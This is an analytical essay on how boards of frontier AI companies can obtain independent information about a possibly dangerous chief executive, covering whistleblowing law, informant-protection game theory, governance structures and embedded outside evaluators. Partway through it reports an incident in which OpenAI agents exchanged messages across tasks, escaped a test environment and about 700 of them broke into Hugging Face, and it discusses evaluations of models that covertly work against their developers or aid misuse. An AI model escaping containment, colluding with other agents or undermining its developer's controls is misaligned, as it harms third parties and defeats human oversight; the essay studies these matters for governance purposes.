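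Germany added its rule in 2021, after Wirecard collapsed. In juris's English translation, the rule lets each audit committee member obtain information "via the committee chairperson, directly from the heads of those corporate units" that handle the committee's subjects, which include accounting, internal controls, risk management and the audit. The chair must share the information with the whole committee. *Leitfaden für Prüfungsausschüsse (Teil 1)* (2023), a guide for audit committees, explains that the same reform made the committee itself compulsory for these companies.

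The management board "is to be informed of this fact without undue delay". On a plain reading, "this fact" means that the committee has obtained information, so the committee doesn't have to pass on what it heard. But the chief executive can then ask the unit head about the conversation. The right also covers only the heads of units, so a director could question the head of risk management but not the engineer. A reluctant committee chair could also delay a request.

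British rules deal more with whistleblowing channels than with directors talking to employees. *SYSC 18 Whistleblowing*, part of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) rulebook, requires banks and insurers to appoint a whistleblowers' champion. The FCA expects this to be a non-executive director if the firm has one. The champion oversees "the integrity, independence and effectiveness of the firm's policies and procedures on whistleblowing", and should have access to independent legal advice. But the champion need not handle individual reports, so a warning about the chief executive may never reach the champion. In its 2015 policy statement, the FCA noted that many respondents thought some of the proposed tasks were unsuitable for a non-executive, and it adjusted the role. A sizeable minority considered the role unnecessary.

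The rules also protect people who leave. A firm can't ask workers to declare that they know of nothing worth disclosing, and any settlement with a worker must say that the worker can still make legally protected disclosures. But a chief executive can still go after a source. In 2016, while the rules were coming into force, Barclays' chief executive, Jes Staley, tried to find out who had written an anonymous letter to the bank about a senior employee Staley had recruited. He did not succeed. Regulators fined him about £642,000 in 2018, but he kept his job.

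California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, is the only one of the three that requires employees' own warnings to reach the board regularly. According to the text on FindLaw, large AI developers must provide "a reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to the person who made a report. They must also share the reports and their responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A quarterly update could have come too late in the invented safety incident, which began five weeks before release.

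The law makes an exception for reports that accuse an officer or director: the duty to share "shall not apply with respect to that officer or director". A company can therefore withhold such a report from an accused chief, but the exception does not forbid anyone from showing it to the chief. The other officers still receive the report, and the chief may have appointed most of them, so a single loyal officer could warn the chief. A stricter rule would send any accusation against the chief only to independent directors.

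The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies further gaps. The law does not say who must run the channel, so the company could choose an executive whom an employee might need to report. It also does not explicitly bar the company from trying to identify an anonymous employee, which is easier if only a small safety team may use the channel. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. A lawsuit is a greater threat, because once an employee shows that the report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway.

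The most serious gap for a board worried about a dangerous chief executive is in the definition of catastrophic risk. A risk counts only if it is of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The definition includes a model that gives expert help with biological weapons, escapes its developer's control, or carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But the institute points out that a cyberattack directed by a human does not count, however large. An employee who discovered that the chief executive was planning one might therefore have no catastrophic risk to report. California's older whistleblowing law would protect an employee who reported a suspected crime to the authorities, but it does not require the company to show the report to the board.

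### How a board can give away its source

Anonymity gives employees little protection if the chief can tell from the board's behaviour that someone has talked. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) analyses this problem as a game between three players. In a company, they would be a board that can intervene, a chief who may be misbehaving, and an employee who knows whether the chief is. The board can't verify the employee's report, and the chief can retaliate against the employee if the board intervenes.

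If the board intervenes only after a report, the chief executive can infer from any intervention that someone has reported. The chief executive can then threaten to punish the employee if the board ever starts investigating. An employee who believes the threat keeps quiet, so the board does nothing and the chief executive never has to carry out the threat. A board that responds too readily to reports can therefore end up receiving none. To prevent this, it should sometimes investigate when nobody has reported anything.

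Suppose 100 companies have guilty chief executives. At 50 of them, an employee tips off the board, which always investigates. The other 50 boards get no tip but still investigate 20% of the time, which adds 10 investigations. Since 50 of the 60 investigations follow a tip, a chief executive who learns of an investigation should think there is an 83% chance that an employee tipped off the board.

| Chance of an investigation without a tip | Investigations among 100 guilty chiefs | Share that followed a tip |
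|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 100% |
| 20% | 60 | 83% |
| 50% | 75 | 67% |
| 100% | 100 | 50% |

The chief executive already knows that half of all employees in this position talk. If the board investigates every tip and half of the cases without one, two-thirds of its investigations still follow a tip, so an investigation makes it more likely that the employee talked. The chief executive learns nothing new about this only if the board investigates every case.

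When the board also investigates without a tip, speaking up adds less to an employee's risk of punishment. If the chief punishes the employee after every investigation, and the board acts only on tips, speaking up raises that risk from zero to 100%. If the board also investigates 20% of the time without a tip, an employee who stays silent already runs a 20% risk, so speaking up adds 80 percentage points. At 50%, it adds 50. The employee's position improves more than these percentages suggest, because the chief must also start punishing people who said nothing or stop carrying out the threat. A chief who punishes loyal staff loses their help and may give them a reason to talk.

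A board could apply the 20% by drawing lots each quarter, which would produce an unprompted investigation about every fifteen months. The investigators would have to examine the same subjects each time, because if they normally review spending but suddenly ask about stray passwords, the chief executive will know that someone has mentioned passwords.

A source is also easier to identify when fewer people know. If there is an 83% chance that someone talked, and everyone who knew is equally likely to have done it, each person has about an 8% chance of being the source when ten people knew and about a 42% chance when two did. A dangerous chief executive would probably tell as few people as possible, and a small group is also easier to intimidate.

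The same reasoning applies to rules that require directors to tell the chief about their contacts. If a German audit committee questions a unit head only once in three years, notifying the management board signals that something is wrong, but the board learns very little from each notice if the committee questions several unit heads every month. Directors could also reduce their need for sources by searching company databases themselves, though only 10% of directors had an online portal of any kind in 2007, according to Sharpe. Reading a database exposes no informant, but the system may record what the directors opened.

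Harsh penalties can also discourage reports. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models a person who may abuse several potential victims. When the punishment is large relative to the benefit of the crime, each victim is more willing to report if they expect others to report too. But a careful abuser avoids abusing several people at once, so a real victim has reason to expect that nobody else will report. In the model, reports can become almost uninformative and the probability of crime is high. Pei and Strulovici suggest reducing the punishment as one remedy.

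Their model fits harassment better than it fits a secret plan that several people have seen. Still, a board that can only keep or dismiss the chief executive may need more testimony than one nervous employee can give. If the board could suspend the chief executive's access to an unreleased AI model for a month while it investigated a report, it could act on weaker evidence, and the employee would have more reason to think reporting was worth the risk.

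### Do hotlines work?

In the largest study of hotlines, *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stubben and Welch analysed nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies, using records from a company that provides such systems. They found that companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) gives figures from an earlier version of the study, which covered over 900 companies. An increase of one standard deviation in use of the system (roughly the difference between average and fairly heavy use) was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 8.9% less paid in settlements the next year. Over three years, companies had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements.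 The researchers found no sign that heavier use of the hotlines led to more reports to regulators.

Companies with more reports had fewer lawsuits. If more reports just meant more trouble, those companies should have had more lawsuits, so the pattern suggests that reports help managers fix problems early. But this was not an experiment, and well-run companies may have both trusting employees and fewer lawsuits. The study also measured reports that managers received and reviewed. It is therefore good evidence that managers learn about problems among their staff through hotlines, but much weaker evidence that directors learn about problems with the chief executive that way.

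Hotlines may be used least at the companies whose boards most need them. In the earlier version, companies used their systems less if their accounts showed more signs of managed earnings or if their managers had strong protection against removal by shareholders. A good hotline may deter manipulation, or executives with something to hide may not promote it. In an article on the site of a hotline provider, NAVEX Global (2018), the researchers add that many executive teams said their goal was zero reports, which is easy to achieve by not telling employees about the system. A director who sees "no reports this quarter" in the board pack should therefore ask how many employees know about the hotline.

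In *Paper Versus Practice*, Soltes (2020) of Harvard Business School tested whether companies respond to reports of misconduct by making four different inquiries to nearly 250 of them. According to ProMarket, he ran into obstacles at a fifth of the companies, such as a disconnected phone line, an email that bounced or a link to the wrong website. Most companies responded promptly once a report got through. The test is convincing because the complaints looked real to the companies. But a prompt reply doesn't show that a company would investigate properly, especially if the complaint were about its chief executive.

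Directors may also give anonymous warnings too little weight. The University of New Hampshire's *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (2010) describes research by James Hunton and Jacob Rose on how audit committees handle such reports. Committee members found anonymous reports less credible than signed ones and were less willing to spend resources on them, Journal of Accountancy reports, and a study of 84 senior internal auditors had similar results. This caution can be reasonable, because an anonymous report may lack detail and investigators can't question its author. But strategy+business also points to a conflict of interest, because directors who pursue a complaint vigorously may uncover a scandal and lose their seats as a result.

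The same article cites a study in which the share of frauds detected by whistleblowers fell from 21% to 16% after Sarbanes-Oxley introduced anonymous channels. This suggests that a hotline alone changes little, though it doesn't show that the channels discouraged anyone, since auditors and others may have started catching more fraud. The Journal of Accountancy recommends that auditors log every complaint and follow the same steps whether or not it is anonymous, which would also leave a record that a director could check later.

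### Objections to going around the chief

Chief executives worry that direct contact will undermine them. An engineer who hears a director ask about a launch may take the question as an order to delay it, and a manager who loses an argument with the chief executive may try to reopen it with the board. Sharpe acknowledges the risk and suggests that directors tell the chief executive afterward about visits and meetings with lower-level managers. Directors can also make it a rule to ask questions and never give instructions.

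She also wants a law or a recognised standard to establish the practice, because asking for access can otherwise cause friction with the chief executive. A chief executive has less reason to take offence if every board does it. Telling the chief executive afterwards works well for ordinary oversight but badly for an inquiry into the chief executive's own conduct. In such an inquiry, directors could report their conversations with employees to an independent chair, who might tell the chief executive each quarter how many had taken place but not with whom.

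Informants have motives of their own. An employee who calls the chief executive dishonest may want the chief executive's job or hold a grudge, and a loyal employee may offer the board reassurance at the chief executive's request. Even sincere informants can pass on hearsay, as some of OpenAI's did. Directors should therefore use these conversations mainly to learn which records to request. The engineer's logs would show 14 intrusions even if the engineer's motive was dislike of the vice-president.

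Financial incentives can keep honest employees quiet. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, found that companies gave ordinary staff more stock options while misreporting their finances. Options pay off only if the share price rises, so an employee who holds them stands to lose money by exposing the misreporting. Companies may have granted the options deliberately to discourage whistleblowing, but they may also have found options a cheap way to pay people while the share price was inflated.

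Directors can respond by seeking out people with less to lose. They could interview employees who are leaving the safety team, or internal auditors whose pay the board sets. They could also interview contractors who test models, although the Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 does not protect these contractors from retaliation. These people may not know about a secret plan, but they have less reason to stay silent about what they do know.

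The hardest objection to answer is that directors may not understand what employees tell them. A director who hears two specialists disagree may side with the more senior one, as George Shultz did at Theranos when he believed Holmes over his grandson. The board can hire its own specialist, and German law expressly allows supervisory boards to commission experts to examine the company's records. Directors can also ask questions that need no technical training, such as whether anyone had recommended holding back the release, which the engineer could have answered with a yes or no.

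## What second sources do AI company boards have now?

A board that wants such answers needs a second source, meaning a channel of information that the chief executive cannot select, edit or shut off. By late 2026 the leading AI companies had several arrangements that might qualify. How much directors can rely on each depends on who appoints the people involved, who pays them, what raw material they see, and whether the chief executive can change or stop their reports.

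### OpenAI's overlapping boards

OpenAI has two boards. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation that builds and sells the AI models. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, accepted this structure in October 2025 after OpenAI agreed to conditions, most of which are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

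Under the memorandum, the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee has an effective right of approval over the company's safety decisions. It can halt a release even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and those of its committees. He also receives everything the directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety.

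These rights help because Delaware law does not clearly let a nonprofit's directors inspect the records of a company the nonprofit controls. But they mostly entitle Kolter to the same papers as the company's directors, so if management tells those directors that "the team has resolved all issues", Kolter reads the same thing.

Another condition requires the company to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the employees, research and models it reasonably needs for its mission. The nonprofit's board decides any dispute about what is reasonable. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) also lists access to the company's employees among the terms. In the invented safety incident, the committee could have used this condition to meet the engineer, if it had known there was a reason to.

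However, the nonprofit's board is not very independent of the company. Nine of its eleven members, including Altman, also sit on the company's board, according to a campaign site's *OpenAI Report Card*. Bret Taylor chairs both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). If Kolter complained that the company was withholding something, most of the people ruling on the complaint would be company directors.

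The committee has used its powers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, quotes Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial that the committee had formally requested two delays. The committee's requests for more data had also held up other releases, and Kolter said nobody had resisted. But the members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help them oversee the company. A board suite of the kind Nili and Kastiel discuss would provide that help.

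The committee gained another specialist on 9 September 2026, when Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, joined the nonprofit's board but not the company's. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within one year and 15% within three. That belief gives him a strong reason to ask questions, and he has the training to understand the answers. In Sharpe's terms, Christiano helps the committee assimilate information, but he can get only the information that the committee's rights allow.

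### Did the committee hear about the 2026 incidents?

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain pieced together the sequence:

- In May, a team noticed that AI agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages, but did not understand the significance.
- On 27 June, the staff who respond to incidents linked suspicious activity to a particular test. They advised that there was no need to stop it.
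- On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later.
- Around 700 agents then took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in.

It is not public whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier warnings, or how soon it learned of the attack. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation. A written report would let later directors check the findings, which was difficult with the WilmerHale review.

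Even a frank chief executive might have had little to tell the committee in June, because the staff who saw the warning signs thought them minor, as staff did in the invented safety incident. A committee that hears only what reaches senior management will miss such warnings too. It would do better with its own copy of the responders' incident log, because entries would reach directors whether or not anyone thought them worth reporting.

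Governments may become a second source. California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. In October the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive cannot choose what such an investigation concludes. Routine supervision is weaker. The attorney general can meet senior OpenAI staff every quarter, but OpenAI helps set the agenda. The attorney general's office also approved OpenAI's restructuring "solely relying upon" what the company had told it.

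### Anthropic's directors and its trust

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has less influence over who sits on the board. Anthropic lists seven directors and says that the Long-Term Benefit Trust appointed a majority of them. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. They choose their own successors in consultation with the company (Anthropic, 2026). Directors appointed by the trust are less likely than co-opted directors to feel they owe their seats to the chief executive.

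The only other executive on the board is the company's president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister. Mitchell hoped a second insider would quietly give independent directors the facts a chief executive had left out, but a close relative seems unlikely to do that. Reed Hastings, one of the trust's appointees, co-founded Netflix, where directors sit in on managers' meetings. He could press for the same practice at Anthropic.

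The trustees may know much less than the directors they appoint. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) says the trustees must receive notice of actions that could significantly alter the company. Anthropic describes their role as choosing directors and advising the board and leadership, but doesn't mention a right to see test results or question staff. Delaware law gives a broad inspection right to directors, but not to trustees. As a shareholder, the trust would have only a narrower right to formal documents, unless its agreement with the company gives it more. The trustees could therefore be deciding which directors to appoint and keep based on what the company tells them.

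Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, creates another channel. Under the October 2024 version, which Anthropic has since rewritten, staff could anonymously report breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who would regularly update the board on serious cases. Reports about that officer would go to one or more directors. The officer is now Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, so staff who distrusted the chief executive would be reporting to one of his long-standing colleagues. The policy also led to the company's risk reports, which outsiders have reviewed.

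In 2026 Anthropic filed an S-1, the document that a company gives US regulators before selling shares to the public. Directors can be personally liable for a material false statement in an S-1 unless they made a reasonable investigation. This gives them a reason to check what officers tell them, which they have very little reason to do under Delaware law because it protects directors who rely on officers. But the directors would be checking the statements in the draft, and a dangerous chief executive would be very unlikely to disclose a hidden plan there.

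### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, so its head, Demis Hassabis, answers to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who answers to the board. The extra layer can help, because Pichai can dismiss Hassabis without waiting for a board meeting. But news from a DeepMind engineer also has to pass through that layer to reach the board. Under the February 2025 version of DeepMind's safety framework, councils of company employees review the response when a model approaches a dangerous level of ability.

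Alphabet's board has an unusual contact with the people building the models: Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder and Alphabet director who has worked directly with the AI teams since about 2023. Brin and the other co-founder, Larry Page, together hold most of the shareholder votes, so Pichai could not easily keep either of them from talking to staff. Alphabet's independent directors benefit only if Brin passes on what he hears.

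At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is both chief executive and chair and controls most of the votes, so the other directors could not dismiss him against his will even if they learned something alarming. But Meta has one of the clearest examples of a second source, which the Federal Trade Commission ordered in 2019 after a privacy scandal. An outside assessor examines the company's privacy programme and reports every quarter to a committee of independent directors. The assessor must gather and test evidence rather than rely mainly on management's assurances, and the commission has a say in who is appointed. The order covers only privacy, but a similar one for AI safety would meet most of the tests that the voluntary arrangements fail.

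Both companies also have some outside evidence about AI. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* reposts METR's account of a joint exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies let METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier AI models, test internal models and see non-public evidence about whether AI agents might cause harm inside the company. METR then wrote each company a private report. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR published but had no editorial control. Directors of Alphabet or Meta could ask for their company's private report, ideally from METR itself.

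SpaceX's AI division, which Elon Musk built up as a separate company, xAI, is the hardest to assess. Musk runs SpaceX and controls it through his shares. It is not public what sources its directors have on the safety of its models, other than Musk and his managers. METR's website lists Amazon and the other four companies among its past partners, but not SpaceX or xAI. Under SB 53, SpaceX's directors should at least get a quarterly account of staff warnings.

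### The case for internal audit

An internal audit unit looks for evidence full time, whereas the arrangements described so far leave directors to find it themselves or wait for someone to bring it. The unit checks whether a company's risk management and controls work, and reports directly to the board, usually through its audit committee. Jonas Schuett, a governance researcher, argues for such units in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023). He describes internal audit as the third line of defence, after the teams that build the models and the risk and compliance staff who advise and question those teams.

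Schuett thinks the auditors could find safety practices that do not work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and take reports from whistleblowers. He argues that AI developers should adopt this established practice before inventing new ones, although he accepts that it might not be enough.

In the invented safety incident, an auditor could sample findings marked "resolved" and trace each one back to the original logs. The auditor would learn that the team had deleted the stray file before repeating the test, and that nobody had passed on the three misleading summaries. No one would have to complain first, and the engineer would not have to approach a director.

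Sampling is more likely to catch repeated misconduct than a single act. Suppose a team closes 60 findings in a quarter and the auditor checks 15 at random. If the team wrongly closed one, the auditor has a 25% chance of picking it. If it wrongly closed four, the chance of picking at least one is about 69%. A dangerous chief executive would probably want to hide one project from almost everyone, and might keep it off the list the auditor samples from. Auditors would have a better chance of finding it if they started from records that are hard to avoid creating, such as those of computer use, payments and access to models.

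Internal auditors are still employees, so the board should approve the head auditor's appointment, pay and dismissal, as it should for anyone else it meets in private. The auditors would also need people who understand AI models. These people are scarce and expensive, and the chief executive may prefer to have them work on the next model.

The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have internal auditors, while Nasdaq, where Alphabet and Meta are listed, does not. Large companies usually have them anyway, but the auditors concentrate on accounts and compliance. It is not publicly known whether those at any leading AI company examine safety tests. Under the October 2025 conditions, OpenAI's Audit & Risk Committee belongs to the company's board, while its safety committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. An auditor's finding about a model could therefore go to the directors with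 less power to act on it. Kolter's right to attend the company's committee meetings partly addresses this problem.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outside evaluators depend less on the chief executive for their careers than internal auditors do. Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models.

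*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which included training metrics, the computing power used in each area, scores for unreleased models and Anthropic's forecasts. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR did not use the unreleased models itself. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times the old one. Part of the evidence was a composite of many benchmark scores, which had risen at about 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, and was confident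 that faster growth in computing power had not caused it.

Directors can learn more from METR's comparison of the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version put the speed-up from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa reports that the private version gave the company's central estimate as just below two and added that exceeding two seemed plausible. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

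The small difference between 1.97 and 2 mattered because the company's safety policy sets thresholds for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of the time was low, but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic stated in an amended S-1 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

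The public report contained no false numbers, but it understated the acceleration. The chief's line about resolved issues in the invented incident was misleading in much the same way. METR noticed the understatement because it could read both versions. Anthropic's directors could also read both versions of any report the company writes for outsiders, and the drafts behind their own board pack.

### What Anthropic kept out of the report

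Anthropic could redact any non-public information. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that the company had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions about risk. METR could still state its main conclusions and say whether they depended on anything it had to leave out.

The company explained that the details could help other developers go faster. This is plausible, and the same concern about speed led Amodei to call for a slowdown. In November, a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied for the company that it could not provide the unredacted report, and accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

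Commercial secrecy is a reason to keep evidence from rivals, but a Delaware company cannot normally use it to withhold information from its own directors. Anthropic's directors could ask METR to brief them on the unredacted findings without any executive present. If they read only the published version, they are relying on a document whose redactions management chose.

A check that METR never finished may matter more to a board than the redactions. Bot Mutiny reports that midway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned examination of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion. There may have been an ordinary reason, such as a lack of time or disagreement over how to classify the computing work. But records of computing power are among the few in which a large secret project would be hard to hide, and the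 company was able to end an outsider's examination of them.

METR's right to disclose such things is valuable because a director who reads that the company dropped a check can ask why and demand the records. Without the disclosure, the director would not know to ask.

METR has shown that it will criticise a company that gives it access. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey had too few respondents and vague questions. But in November METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. An evaluator that takes no money from a company can still depend on it for access, and its staff may hope to work there.

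These reviews also depend on the company being fairly honest. After its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR warned that its practices at the time would not be robust against a developer trying to game the review. METR has since had far better access, but it still relies largely on records the company provides.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

Anthropic has since made the arrangement more permanent. By October, six METR employees had workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools at its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic kept the power to require some redactions. It says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

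Altman promised in September that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access" too. Later that month, the company published principles for outside assessors. One is that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That is sensible for a security hole, but it also gives management time to prepare its explanation.

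OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo's terms are the most detailed in public, and they differ from those METR had for its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research:

| | METR at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is AI speeding up the company's research? | Do models try to undermine the company's controls, and would it notice? |
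| Team | About 2.5 full-time staff for eleven weeks | Six people for four months |
| Talking to staff | About fifteen interviews | Approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before serious talks with anyone else who approaches it |
| Redactions | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| What the evaluator can disclose about limits | That redactions happened, and whether findings depended on them | How redactions affect the conclusions, and any refusal to confirm what staff said |

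Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its limits as essential. The most restrictive rule covers conversations with employees. Apollo, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), says it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule is useful because it keeps gossip out of the reports, and Sutskever's memo showed how hearsay can weaken a case. But Apollo could publish an employee's worry about senior management only if management agreed to confirm it or Apollo could prove it another way.

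Sydney Von Arx, the founder of another safety research group, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

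The four organisations will not be equally useful to a board. Goodfire will mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role resembles contract work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Directors may find Transluce's work the most useful of the four, because the reliability of any reassurance they get about a model depends on the quality of the tests behind it.

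None of these evaluators is assigned to investigate the chief executive. Apollo will examine whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions. A model that helped the chief executive misuse it could pass, because it would not be working against the chief executive's intentions. METR could see signs of a secret project in training records, but its largest assessment measured the speed of research. A board that wanted evaluators to look for misuse by executives would have to add that question to their terms and choose the evaluators itself.

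### Amodei's proposal for a legal requirement

All these evaluators are at the companies by invitation, which a company can decline to renew. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed making some of this evaluation compulsory. His plan for US legislation includes evaluators inside the leading AI companies, mandatory risk assessments and outside testing. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

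A legal requirement would remove the threat to evaluators' access that METR itself had noted, and would cover companies that now invite no evaluators. All the companies would follow the same rule, so none could gain an advantage by being more secretive. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The criticism is partly fair if only large companies can afford to comply, but Amodei wants the rules to apply to the few developers of the most powerful models.

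The proposal does not prove that Amodei can be trusted. Baldenius and colleagues found that a chief executive may want more monitors for reasons other than good faith, and one could support evaluators while expecting to influence which ones the company gets. The requirement would give directors a real second source if someone other than management chose the evaluators, the evaluators could speak to any employee, and they gave the independent directors their full findings before the company could redact them.

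## What if the chief executive controls the AI systems that write the board's reports?

Even a board with good outside evaluators gets most of its routine information from the board pack, and managers have started to write board packs with AI. In the hypothetical safety incident, the engineer's note passed through a team lead, a vice-president and the chief executive before it became one line. An AI system could write that line directly from the engineer's logs. This would bypass three people who might soften the news but might also notice if someone else had softened it.

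### How much boards and managers use AI

In a survey of 104 directors of US public companies, 82% had used generative AI for board work in the previous six months, up from 66% in September 2025. Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce* also reports that 54% said their company had no guidance on it. The most common uses include learning about unfamiliar technical subjects, preparing for discussions and summarising board papers (Morrison, 2026, in *AI*). Diligent, which helped run the survey, sells board software with AI features.

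Companies often don't know whether their directors use AI for board work. Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026) surveyed mainly company secretaries and in-house lawyers. Among those at public companies, 71% were unsure whether directors had used AI for their meetings, and 47% said the company did not expressly support such use. Only 8% said their company expected directors to check AI output for accuracy or have a person review it.

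The pattern is similar in Norway. For *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom*, Lang, Lien and Timmermans (2026) surveyed 777 board members and found that almost three in four had at least tried AI in board work. Of those users, 40% used it to read or summarise papers before a meeting, and 82% used public tools such as ChatGPT. Only 23% of respondents said their organisation provided AI tools for the board. People interested in AI were more likely to answer, so Lang and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit.

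A director who pastes confidential papers into a public chatbot takes a serious security risk. But the chief executive does not control that chatbot, whereas they may control the summary that comes with the board papers.

These surveys have less detail on the managers who write the papers. AICD's *AI use by directors and boards*, a guide from the Australian directors' institute that draws on interviews, describes managers using AI to find trends for board packs and tailor the material for the directors who will read it. Company secretaries use it to edit papers and suggest agenda items. Some comments in Deloitte's survey also described managers or governance staff preparing board materials with AI.

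In a survey of Irish directors, 76% said an AI summary should only supplement their own reading of the board papers, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI skills vary among Irish business chiefs*. Reading the papers protects directors against a bad summary, but not against papers that leave something out.

### Where a chief could intervene

A reporting system can use only the records it can read, so whoever connects it to the company's databases limits what its reports can cover. In *The Artificially Intelligent Boardroom*, Larcker, Seru and colleagues (2025) consider the broadest form of access, in which directors can question an AI system that can read everything in the company's data store. They expect AI to narrow the gap between what managers and directors know, but they think boards might not want unlimited access, for legal reasons. Someone would also have to decide which data to restrict.

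AICD recommends giving directors' tools much narrower access, limited to current and past board papers and governance documents, without detailed operational records. This is meant to preserve what the guide calls the "deliberate information asymmetry" between board and management, so that directors don't start doing managers' jobs or take on more legal risk.

Limiting an AI system to board papers may suit a company with a sound chief executive, but the system then contains only what managers chose to tell the board. The Real Estate Institute of New South Wales has an AI adviser of roughly this kind, called Alice, which answers directors' questions from an iPad during meetings. It draws on the institute's board papers, policies and constitution, plus property regulation. It could remind directors of a decision they had forgotten, but it couldn't tell them about an incident that managers had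 left out of the board papers.

The chief executive's staff can also write the system's standing instructions. "Keep it to two pages, lead with customers and avoid technical detail" is reasonable advice for any board paper, but following it would have removed the engineer's warning in the invented incident. Directors might never see these instructions, but they could ask the company to print them at the end of every report, along with any changes since the last one.

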